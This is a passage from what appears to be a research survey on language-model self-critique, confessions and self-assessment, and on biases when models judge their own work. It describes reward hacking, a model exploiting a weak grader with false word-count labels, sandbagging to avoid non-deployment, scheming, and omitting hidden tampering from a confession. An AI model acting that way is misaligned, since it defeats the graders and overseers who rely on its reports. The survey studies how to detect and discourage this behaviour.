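The second stage uses reinforcement learning. A judge such as GPT-4o reads the model's whole solution and rates the self-criticism in it from 0 to 10. If the model calls a correct step wrong, or a wrong step correct, the score can't exceed 2. Vague doubt scores at most 5, and finding and fixing an error scores 6 to 8. The final method combines this score with a reward for the right answer, and it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average to 65.1%.

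The penalty for invented flaws works only if the judge recognizes them. In the comparison by Wang, Yue and Chen, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school math contest, while the student it might be judging solved 55.6% before this training. Checking a step may be easier than solving the whole problem, but the paper doesn't report how often the judge's ratings were right.

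Its measure of effective reflection doesn't settle this either. It counts the words that signal reflection and takes the share that occur in correct solutions. This share rose from 0.38 to 0.54 for the 7-billion-parameter model over both stages, but it can rise because more solutions are correct, even if the reflections change nothing.

In a separate test, the model critiqued another model's AIME solutions, 23.3% of which were correct. After one round of correction, 20.0% were correct with the untrained critic, 33.3% after self-critique fine-tuning and 50.0% after reinforcement learning. But the fully trained model solved 63.1% of the same problems from scratch, so it could have corrected many solutions by solving the problems again, without finding the original error.

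### Different prompts for right and wrong answers

*Double-Checker* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also trains models to criticize and revise their solutions, but larger models write the training examples. Xu, Chen and colleagues first asked two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to criticize their own work. The 7-billion-parameter model never wrote an informative critique, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so in 8.5% of cases.

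To create better examples, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 solve problems, and a program checked each answer. They used one critique prompt for correct answers and another for wrong ones. Each prompt stated whether the answer was correct, asked for an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict, and instructed the model not to reveal that it had known the verdict in advance. When the solution was wrong, the model also wrote a revision, and the researchers kept the example only if the new answer was correct.

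The answer key gives the critic the right verdict, but doesn't ensure that its reasons are right. The key shows that a wrong solution contains an error, but not where. When a solution is correct, the requirement to make suggestions may still encourage the critic to find fault. The student is also trained to express a certainty that came from the answer key, which it won't have later.

The full training set had 1,730 examples, including ordinary solutions. After training, the student solves a problem, then criticizes and revises its solution until it judges the answer correct or reaches a limit, which is three rounds for the smaller model and one for the larger. The smaller model averaged 61.9% on five tests, compared with 51.1% before training and 53.9% after training on the same problems without critiques. The larger model averaged 75.4%, compared with 64.3% before training and 71.6% after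 training without critiques.

Scores before the first critique help separate the effect of training with critiques from the effect of using them at test time. On the 2024 AIME, the smaller model's first answers were right 57.3% of the time, about the same as after training without critiques (57.1%). One round of criticism raised this to 62.7%, and three rounds to about 66.5%, so its gain on the AIME came from using critiques at test time. The larger model's first answers were right 77.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% after training without critiques, and criticism added only about two points. The researchers did not have the trained models revise without a critique, so some of the gain at test time may come from the extra attempts.

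### Who wrote the critiques, and what the critic knew

| Study and student | Author of the critiques | Help from the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, smaller students | A larger model | The critic saw reference actions or the target product |
| Zeng and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B | The student | The critic saw reference actions or the target product |
| Jin and colleagues | A smaller model | Used only to filter critiques |
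| Wang, Song and colleagues | The student | Used only to filter critiques |
| Xu and colleagues | Two larger models | The critic knew whether the answer was right |

Only Wang, Song and colleagues trained a model on critiques it had written of its own work without help, and even they used an answer key to remove critiques that reached the wrong conclusion.

A model can be given the correct answer and still be a poor critic. Maniparambil and colleagues gave several critics the same reference solutions and asked them to find errors in solutions by Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-5.2 quoted a passage within five sentences of a confirmed error in 57% to 67% of the wrong solutions, depending on the task. Qwen3-1.7B did so in only 18% to 21% of its own wrong solutions, partly because it often paraphrased a passage instead of quoting it exactly.

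A critic with a reference solution may also object to a valid solution because it uses a different method. The grader's prompt in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) therefore calls the reference "an answer key, not a required path" and tells the grader to keep to the student's approach where the reasoning is correct.

Imperfect self-critiques can still be useful for training. In a small experiment with 320 logic puzzles, Maniparambil and colleagues found that training an Olmo model with its own critiques produced most of the gain that a stronger model's critiques did. In another test, a larger Olmo model could see the reference while it criticized its wrong solutions to mathematics problems, then continued from the first sentence it had flagged. On 19 problems that it had failed in all eight earlier attempts, 9.3% of its new attempts succeeded, compared with 4.3%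 when it restarted from a fixed point with only a general prompt to correct its reasoning. Because the restart point also differed between the two conditions, the critique's explanation may account for only part of the gain.

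## Confessions: rewarding a model for reporting its own failures

Developers can use an answer key to discard self-critiques that reach the wrong conclusion, but many tasks have no answer key. In December 2025, OpenAI tested a way to train accurate self-reports without one. It trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to answer and then write a confession, a second output about whether the answer had followed its instructions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data.

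### What the model has to report

The model writes a confession when the developer, rather than the user, requests one in a system message. The model must list every explicit and implicit instruction its answer should have satisfied and assess whether the answer satisfied each one. It must also list any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgment calls.

In one example, a user asks for a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport, with sentences of 12 and 18 words in turn. In its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, the model notes that exact counts are hard and that it should approximate. It then labels the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" as if the counts were right. In its confession, it reports that it described the sport as requested but did not meet the word counts, and that the first sentence does not seem to have 12 words. (OpenAI translated the exchange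 into English, so counting the words in the printed version proves nothing.)

A separate reward model grades the confession on whether it lists every instruction, accurately assesses the answer's compliance with each, and reports every uncertainty. The reward model has no labels showing whether the answer actually complied. The researchers also didn't show it the chain of thought. When asked about the work, Barak, Wu and colleagues said that showing the chain of thought had not helped much, and that they wanted a method that would still work if people could no longer read future models' reasoning.

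### Why the two rewards are separate

The confession and the answer are rewarded separately, so the model loses no reward by admitting a failure. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where a wrongdoer can collect a reward for turning himself in and still keep the loot.

Suppose a model earned 1 point by cheating on a programming task. A confession that denies the cheating passes the grader half the time and earns 0.5 points on average, while one that admits it passes 80% of the time and earns 0.8. If admitting the cheating canceled the point for the answer, the model would average 1.5 points in total for lying and 0.8 for telling the truth. With separate rewards, it keeps the point for the answer either way and averages 0.3 more by telling the truth. It also can't gain by cheating just to have something easy to confess,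 because the reward for the confession doesn't reinforce the answer. DeepSeekMath-V2, by contrast, combined the rewards for a proof and its self-critique into one total.

Rewarding confessions works only if the grader is more likely to accept the truth than a lie. Barak and colleagues argue that it usually is, even when the model can easily fool the same grader about its answer. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, it gets more reward on average by cheating. But once it has cheated, it can show how it tricked the tests, and the grader only has to check that claim instead of searching the whole answer for faults. Blatant cheating should be especially easy to prove.

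The researchers tested this by training a model with a weak grader that scored both its answers and its confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the grader often miscounted. The model learned to exploit this with tricks such as the false labels in the chef's letter, so the grader caught fewer and fewer of the faulty answers. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training the model reported nearly all its failures. This is good evidence that a flawed grader can still train honest confessions, though the task made it easier, because a wrong word count is simple to explain and simple to check once the model has pointed it out.

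### The incentive to confess only small faults

A subtler form of cheating might be harder to explain to the grader. In the online discussion of Barak and colleagues' post, one commenter imagined a model that has tampered with a measurement in a way the grader has only a 0.1% chance of noticing. If the model admits the tampering, the grader has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the explanation and marking it as inaccurate. If an accepted confession earns 1 point and a rejected one earns 0, a confession that lists a few minor problems but omits the tampering earns 0.999 points on average, while one that includes it earns 0.95.

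The commenter proposed a bonus for the worst problem that the model accurately confesses. In this example, the bonus would need to be only about 0.05 points. If the grader had a 20% chance of understanding the explanation, the bonus would need to be about 4 points, four times the ordinary reward.

The research team replied that it was designing the reward to penalize omissions heavily and exploring ways to give the grader more computation than the model it grades. But the penalty applies only if the grader detects the omission. At a 0.1% chance of detection, the model would have to lose about 49 points for a detected omission before admitting the tampering became the better choice. More computation for the grader may help more than a heavier penalty, since it raises the chance of detection.

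Another commenter objected that if the model reports no problems, verifying that report is as hard as checking the original answer. A confession is therefore easier to check than the answer only when it names a fault.

### How often failures went unreported

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks that differed from its training and were meant to provoke bad behavior. The tasks covered reward hacking, instruction violations, hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact) and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. On average, the model failed to comply and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases.

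OpenAI appears to define the 4.4% figure as a share of all cases, not of failures. If the model misbehaved in 80% of cases, it hid or overlooked about one failure in 18. If it misbehaved in 20%, the share would be more than one in five. The average also doesn't show which kinds of failure the model missed most. In its announcement, OpenAI gives no average for false confessions, in which the model admits a failure that didn't happen, but describes errors in confessions as typically benign.

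Barak and colleagues later used a newer, somewhat better version of the method to examine what training had changed. They gave a judge model a definition of the bad behavior in each test and had it classify the confessions. When the behavior had not occurred, the model usually denied it or didn't mention it, about as often before training as after. This suggests that the trained model was not simply confessing to everything.

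When the behavior had occurred, training made the model much more likely to state that it had broken a specific instruction, rather than say it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging (performing badly on purpose), in which the model had learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, it seemed to confess less often in this test, but when the researchers read the confessions, they found that most of the apparent misses were borderline. The model admitted to giving wrong answers but left out that it had done so to stay under the limit, which is what a safety researcher would most want to know.

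### Confessions and the chain of thought

Developers can also look for misbehavior by having another model, called a monitor, read the chain of thought. In many of Barak and colleagues' tests, a monitor did worse with a confession than with the chain of thought, though in some cases confessions improved detection. Many of these tests checked whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which a list of broken instructions might not include. The researchers also warn that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

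A confession has one possible advantage over an outside monitor. The model that writes the confession has the same weights as the model that wrote the answer, and it can draw on the internal activations from writing that answer, including reasoning that never appeared in the text. The researchers don't yet know how much this helps. They suggest testing whether a model's confessions are more accurate for its own answers than for another model's.

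Confessions could also help developers correct a model's training. If a model confesses that it fooled the grader with false word counts, developers learn that the grader needs fixing.

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues still hoped to test confessions at a larger scale. Because the method needs no labels, they think developers could use it throughout a model's reinforcement learning, not just in special tests of honesty. In the discussion, they mention deployment only as a possibility, describing what they would have to do "if we deploy models with confessions".

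OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't mention confessions in its description of how the later model was trained, though the description is too general to rule them out. The card's deception tests instead measure honesty in the main answer. In coding tasks, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often. But Astra was also less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that it needs methods that don't depend on reading that reasoning, and confessions are one candidate.

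### Anthropic's self-assessment

Anthropic already uses self-reports in a released model, but to detect misuse by users rather than the model's own failures. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a system that asks Claude to assess the safety of the conversation right after each reply. Claude states whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. It also adds a one-sentence explanation. The paper cites the confessions work as one of its starting points.

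Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment requires only a short instruction and a few more tokens. It adds less than 2% to the computation, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the conversation.

A stronger model, prompted to act as a classifier, flagged some conversations as potentially harmful. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of those conversations and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement between the two models, so they leave out misuse that both missed, and the classifier may have been wrong about some of the 22% that Claude didn't flag.

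A false-positive rate of 1% can mean that most flags are wrong, because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose the classifier would flag 1,000 out of a million conversations. Claude would flag 780 of these and about 9,990 others, so only 7% of its flags would be correct. To reduce this problem, Anthropic groups the flags by organization every night and looks for accounts with several serious ones. If false alarms were independent, a harmless account with 20 conversations would have about a 0.1% chance of collecting three or more. They probably aren't, since a security researcher may ask many questions that look like an attack.

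The cases Anthropic later investigated are better evidence that the assessments find real problems. 凤凰网 reports that the assessments exposed a single customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and that Anthropic reported the violations to the US center for missing and exploited children. In September 2026, the assessments also uncovered a group using Claude to automate romance and investment scams. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment found some large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

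Anthropic trained Claude to write the assessments but doesn't use them to reward Claude's replies. It first fine-tuned Claude on assessments by the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, training only on the assessment text so that Claude would not learn from the harmful conversations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct formatting, correct labels and a priority score close to the stronger model's. The training therefore aimed, in part, for a high rate of agreement with a stronger model.

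Still, Claude seems to have generalized beyond the kinds of misuse it was trained on. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, it detected those kinds of misuse almost as well. Capability mattered much more. Among four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, again at a 1% false-positive rate.

The assessments worked less well for blocking attacks as they happened, reducing attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. An attacker who is blocked can tell which message triggered the block and reword it. Anthropic therefore runs the system in the background.

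These results are encouraging but indirect evidence for self-critique, because Claude mainly judges the user's request here. It can recognize that someone else is planning a fraud without having to find a mistake in its own work. A model that judges its own answer in the same conversation may be too lenient.

### Failures the model does not recognize

Almost all the missed confessions in OpenAI's tests came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't detected its mistake. Reassuringly, this suggests the model rarely hid a failure it had detected. But it also means confessions are least useful for mistakes the model can't detect.

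Training for honesty can close the gap that Saunders and colleagues found between the flaws a model detects and the flaws it names, but it doesn't help the model detect more. If a model recognizes 70 out of 100 failures, it can knowingly report only those 70, even if it is perfectly honest. For example, a model that believes a bridge opened in 1931, when it opened in 1913, can honestly say in its confession that it gave the correct year. If the grader has no reference and holds the same false belief, it will reward that confession.

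An honest report can still help with the other 30 if it describes how the model reached its answer. The model may not know that 1931 is wrong, but it can report that it answered from memory and looked nothing up. It may also doubt the year, and that doubt belongs in the confession's list of uncertainties. A reader could use either remark to decide what to check. Kimi K2's rubrics discouraged such remarks in the answer itself. With a separate confession, a developer could keep the decisive answer and still learn which parts the model doubted.

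## Tests of whether models find their own errors

An honest model can only report the errors it detects. How many it detects depends on what it knows and where the answer appears in the conversation. In several experiments, models missed errors in their own messages that they caught when the same text came from a user.

### Reviewing an answer without outside help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which a model tries to correct its answer without feedback on whether it is right and without tools or outside sources. After the model solved a problem, they gave it the prompt "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", then asked it to improve the answer based on those problems. Llama-2 received a more neutral review prompt. The table shows the percentage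 of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

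In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost \$5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends \$75 in 30 days. Asked to find problems with its answer, it wrote that it had made a mistake and changed the answer to a wrong one. Asking for problems implies that there are some, but GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also lost accuracy when given more neutral requests. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than to correct a wrong one.

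Earlier studies reported large gains from self-correction because their programs checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the revision once they matched. Revision therefore could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. With this method, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, but this is weak evidence of self-correction because each question has five options. Guessing at random among the untried options would fix half of the wrong answers in two rounds and raise the score to about 88%.

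Huang and colleagues also found that some apparent gains came from information in the critique request that was missing from the initial prompt. In a test of Self-Refine, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt didn't clearly require all of them, but the feedback step included an instruction to look for missing ones. When the researchers required all the concepts in the initial prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of them without a review and 75.1% after several rounds of feedback and revision.

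Criticism between copies of a model had a similar problem. On GSM8K, several copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers and reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

### How newer models compare

Newer models benefit more often from rechecking their answers. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on logic puzzles, reasoning problems and word games. Averaged over the models, accuracy or game scores rose on every test, but how often the models fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones differed greatly between tasks.

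The table compares SAT puzzles with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. In a SAT puzzle, the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The percentages come from the shares of changed answers that Stav and colleagues report.

| Model | SAT: wrong answers fixed | SAT: right answers spoiled | HLE: wrong answers fixed | HLE: right answers spoiled |
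|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on HLE) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

A model can check a SAT solution by putting the values into the formula, so it rarely abandons a right answer. On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned about three quarters of its right answers, but its accuracy still rose from 11.0% to 13.5% because it had so many wrong answers to change. A higher score after a review therefore doesn't show that the model could tell which answers were wrong. The rates at which models abandoned right answers on HLE are rough, since most of the models had few right answers before the review.

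Results for reasoning models are mixed. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested plain self-review as a baseline on 170 contest problems. With thinking turned on, GPT-5.4-mini at low reasoning effort improved from 50.6% to 60.6%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash at high effort fell from 88.8% to 84.1%, a loss of eight problems. The review may have let GPT-5.4-mini do thinking it had not yet done, whereas DeepSeek had probably done more checking already and had more right answers to lose.

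Extra attempts may explain part of GPT-5.4-mini's gain, but probably not all of it. A method that sampled three solutions and chose the most consistent answer reached only 54.7%, although it used different prompts. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) also notes that a reasoning model already deliberates before it answers, so a test of self-review measures only the value of one more explicit revision, not the effect of the model's reasoning training.

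### The self-correction blind spot

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to do so or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals, and the answer given is 3. The model either continues its own reply, which already contains the wrong answer, or writes a new reply to a user message that contains both the question and the wrong answer.

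If a model corrects the user's error but not its own, it can't be for lack of knowledge. Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

$1 - \dfrac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$.

A value of 0 means the model does equally well in both cases, and a value of 1 means it never recovers from the error in its own reply. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives the average percentage of correct final answers.

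| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| GSM8K problems with planted errors | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder math with errors from model-written solutions | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also reduced it, but by less.

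Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers usually polish them, so the examples seldom show a writer noticing a mistake and correcting it. In five common datasets for training ordinary assistants, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, although over 98% of the examples were not about math. This suggests that the model learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than more mathematics.

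Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. Adding "Wait" also raised ordinary models' accuracy nearly to the level of their reasoning versions. DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, compared with 90.8% for DeepSeek-R1.

Tsui also measured how two models' internal activations differed between an error in the model's own reply and the same error in a user's message. Removing this difference while Llama-3.1-8B processed an error in its own reply raised its accuracy on the GSM8K problems from 1.9% to 31.4%. A random change of the same size raised it only to 2.8%. "Wait" hardly affected this part of the activations, so it seems to work in another way.

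The 64.5% figure probably overstates how often a model would miss its own errors if someone asked it for a critique. When the error is in the model's own reply, nobody has asked it to check anything, and it can simply stop. When the error is in a user's message, the model has to write a new reply, as it would after a critique request. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from the effect of position in the conversation.

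The test also contains only wrong answers, so a model that treated every answer as wrong would do well. Huang and colleagues had found that second-guessing can make a model abandon a right answer, and Tsui didn't measure how often "Wait" does this.

Most of the errors were also not the tested model's own. Phan and colleagues had found that models recover from planted errors much more often than from their own. When Tsui showed three models mistakes they had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, even when the mistakes appeared in a user's message. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

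### Rating code in a fresh context and in the same conversation

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested models that were asked to judge their work. The models wrote patches, or code changes, to fix reported problems in real software, then rated how correct the patches were. Running the software's tests showed which patches worked. The researchers compared three formats:

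- In a fresh context, a user's message presents the patch as a proposed solution and asks for a rating.
- In the previous-turn format, the patch appears as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

The ratings are useful if working patches score higher than failing ones. The researchers measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings would score 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would score 1.

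When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means that, comparing a working patch with a failing one, GPT-5 rated the failing patch higher in about 1% of pairs in a fresh context and 11% in the same turn.

The AUROC fell because failing patches gained more points than working ones. Adding one point to every patch's score would not have lowered it, because the working patches would have stayed just as far ahead. In training, a reward inflated mainly for bad outputs does less to discourage them.

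The high AUROC in a fresh context also shows that GPT-5 could recognize most of these failures, so when it overrated a failing patch in the original conversation, it usually didn't lack the knowledge to judge it correctly. With subtler bugs, missing knowledge might matter more and the format less.

Khullar and colleagues call this self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the model took it. In this test, the format alone did not produce the bias. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches presented as its own earlier replies. Across models, the bias was usually strongest when a model rated code it had actually written. This suggests that models recognize their own work in some way, though the researchers don't know how. In a separate test with computer-use tasks, some ratings shifted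 even for actions the model had not generated.

The researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could think before it rated the security risk of its code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. This is compatible with the small blind spots of reasoning models because the tasks differ. Reasoning training teaches a model to change course while it is solving a problem, which does not necessarily make it stricter about work it has already finished.

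The researchers also had models rate insecure patches in a fresh context, changing only whether the prompt named the model itself, another model, or no one as the author. Each model's average ratings differed by no more than about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The patch's position had a much larger effect than its stated author.

### When the stated author does matter

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a clear effect of such statements. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200, then rated their own and one another's sets from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence. The judges could not recognize their own style because every idea was already written.

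In the main comparison, the prompt described a set either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The first label raised the average score by 0.43 points relative to the second, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labeled as their own. Six of them scored sets labeled as their own higher than unlabeled sets, and sets labeled as another model's lower than unlabeled sets.

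The effect sizes in the two studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, while half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals rated from 1 to 10, the label shifted the overall score by 0.20 points. That is about 2% of the range, which would fall well within the variation that Khullar and colleagues considered small. Chae and colleagues could detect a small but consistent shift because they had thousands of ratings of matched sets.

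The task probably explains some of the remaining difference. An insecure patch contains a specific weakness that the judge can look for, but the originality of story ideas has no correct score, so a label can influence the judge more. The replication partly supports this. A self-label raised ratings of the proposals' novelty and excitement but lowered ratings of their feasibility by 0.12 points. Chae and colleagues leave open whether labels matter for answers that can be checked.

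### Preference without a label

A model might also favor its own text when nobody identifies the author. Chae and colleagues tested this with unlabeled sets, and seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores than the others. Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets an average of 4.88 and the others 3.79. But nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's sets highly, so those sets may have been better.

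The researchers therefore adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge. They also excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The advantage for a judge's own sets then fell to 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06. With all ten judges included, a simpler analysis still showed an advantage of 0.18 points, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences in how much each judge favored itself.

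Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reached a similar result by reanalyzing an earlier experiment in which five models chose between human- and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. Żatuchin compared how often each model chose its own descriptions with how often it chose the other models', after accounting for the appeal of each writer's text and each judge's general liking for model-written text. Models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The analysis would have detected a true difference of five points 97% of the time, but it can't rule out one of two or three points.

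The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin discloses a commercial interest, since he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. The data are public, however, and each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. A critic model from another company may therefore have much the same preferences as the model whose text it reviews.

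Both results are consistent with the experiments with code. Chae and colleagues, like Żatuchin, looked for a preference in a fresh context without labels, and GPT-5 judged its own patches well in that format. Khullar and colleagues found bias when the work stayed in the conversation where the model produced it.

In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged answers to questions about medical images without being told the source of each answer. On average, they favored their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong. This is likely because a model that misreads a scan when answering will probably misread it again when checking. Żatuchin offers a similar explanation for another experiment, in which models preferred passages they had written. Such a passage restates what the model already believes, so the model may be responding to the content rather than the authorship.

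The other study, *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), tested four models within the conversation that produced their work and found no clear bias. The models judged corrections to their drafts that a program had confirmed to be valid, and accepted them about as readily as a model that had not written the draft. The difference of 5.1 percentage points could have been due to chance, though the study could not rule out effects of up to about 13 points. Judging a specific correction is also easier than finding a flaw unaided, and authorship may matter less once someone has pointed to the problem.

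### Where to put the text being criticized

The evidence favors asking for a critique in a new conversation. The user's message should contain the text, the original request and any source material, without naming an author. Khullar and colleagues also recommend a new context, although it takes more computation because the model has to process the material again. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes separate sessions for writing and reviewing for similar reasons, but does not measure whether they remove the blind spot.

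Several of the earlier training methods used the less favorable format. Bai and colleagues put their critique requests directly after the response in the same conversation. DeepSeek's proof generator wrote its proof and self-critique in one response, so self-attribution bias could explain part of its leniency toward its own proofs, though DeepSeek didn't test this. In Constitutional AI, however, the critiques often overstated the harm, so a request that pushes for criticism can apparently overcome any leniency a model has toward its own work.

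Telling the critic that another model wrote the text might make it even stricter. But Chae and colleagues had no correct scores for comparison, so their results don't show whether the lower scores were more accurate or just harsher.

Before relying on a critic, developers should test it on outputs from the model it will review, in the format they plan to use. Testing on another model's outputs would not have revealed the drop in GPT-5's AUROC. The test should also include good outputs, because a critic can catch every error by rejecting everything.

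A new conversation doesn't help when the model has learned something false, such as the wrong opening date for the bridge. To catch these errors, the critic needs a source, a tool or another model that has the correct information.

A developer has to request a confession in the original conversation, because a fresh copy of the model given only the final answer has no record of how the original reached it. The developer can still send the answer to a fresh context for a critique.

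## Tests of how the critique prompt changes what is found

After moving an answer to a fresh context, a developer still has to decide what to ask about it, and the wording greatly affects what a model reports. In one experiment, defining the possible errors in the prompt more than doubled the share of omissions a model found. In another, when the prompt stated a number of errors, that number largely determined how many most of the models reported.

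### Naming the kinds of error

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared three requests on explanations of moral judgments. Each explanation started from a picture and a short description and concluded that an action was acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers planted one error in each faulty explanation. They deleted a necessary step (an omission), rewrote a sentence to contradict an earlier one (a contradiction), or added a detail from neither the picture nor the description (a hallucination).

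The generic prompt asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The taxonomy prompt defined the three types of error and asked which, if any, were present. The omission-targeted prompt also told the model to check whether the explanation left out a premise needed for the verdict. The table gives the percentage of explanations in which the model reported an error.

| Prompt | False alarms on clean text | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Hallucinations found |
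|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20 | 31 | 75 | 82 |
| Taxonomy | 20 | 79 | 98 | 99 |
| Omission-targeted | 50 | 90 | 82 | 80 |

The definitions raised the detection of omissions by 48 points without increasing false alarms. The extra instruction about omissions added 11 points, but false alarms rose from 20% to 50%, and the model found fewer of the other errors. Park and colleagues suspect that the model applied the omission category too freely.

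Suppose 20 out of 100 explanations have an omission and the rest are clean. With the generic prompt, the model would find about 6 of the omissions and raise 16 false alarms, so about 28% of its alarms would be correct. With the taxonomy, it would find 16 omissions and again raise 16 false alarms, so 50% would be correct. With the omission-targeted prompt, it would find 18 omissions but raise 40 false alarms, so 31% would be correct.

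The taxonomy's advantage may come partly from making the question clearer. A summary of the council item that leaves out the cyclists contains no false statement or faulty inference, so a model could reasonably answer that it has no "factual or logical error". The 800 participants who answered the generic question had the same difficulty. They noticed 39% of the omissions but more than 65% of the contradictions and hallucinations.

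The comparison may also make the taxonomy prompt look better than it is, because the researchers had screened the test material using a model with the same taxonomy. They discarded explanations in which that model did not detect the planted error, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

A developer writing a critique prompt can only name the errors they expect. Park and colleagues point out that this is circular, since the errors that most need detecting may be the ones nobody anticipated. Ending the prompt with an open question about any other problems might help, but they didn't test this.

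### Asking more than once

Asking the same question repeatedly helped find omissions much less than defining them did. In a test with five independent calls for each of 50 explanations that had an omission, 28.4% of the calls found it, and at least one of the five calls found it in 42% of the explanations. If every omission had been equally easy to find, the second figure would have been about 81%.

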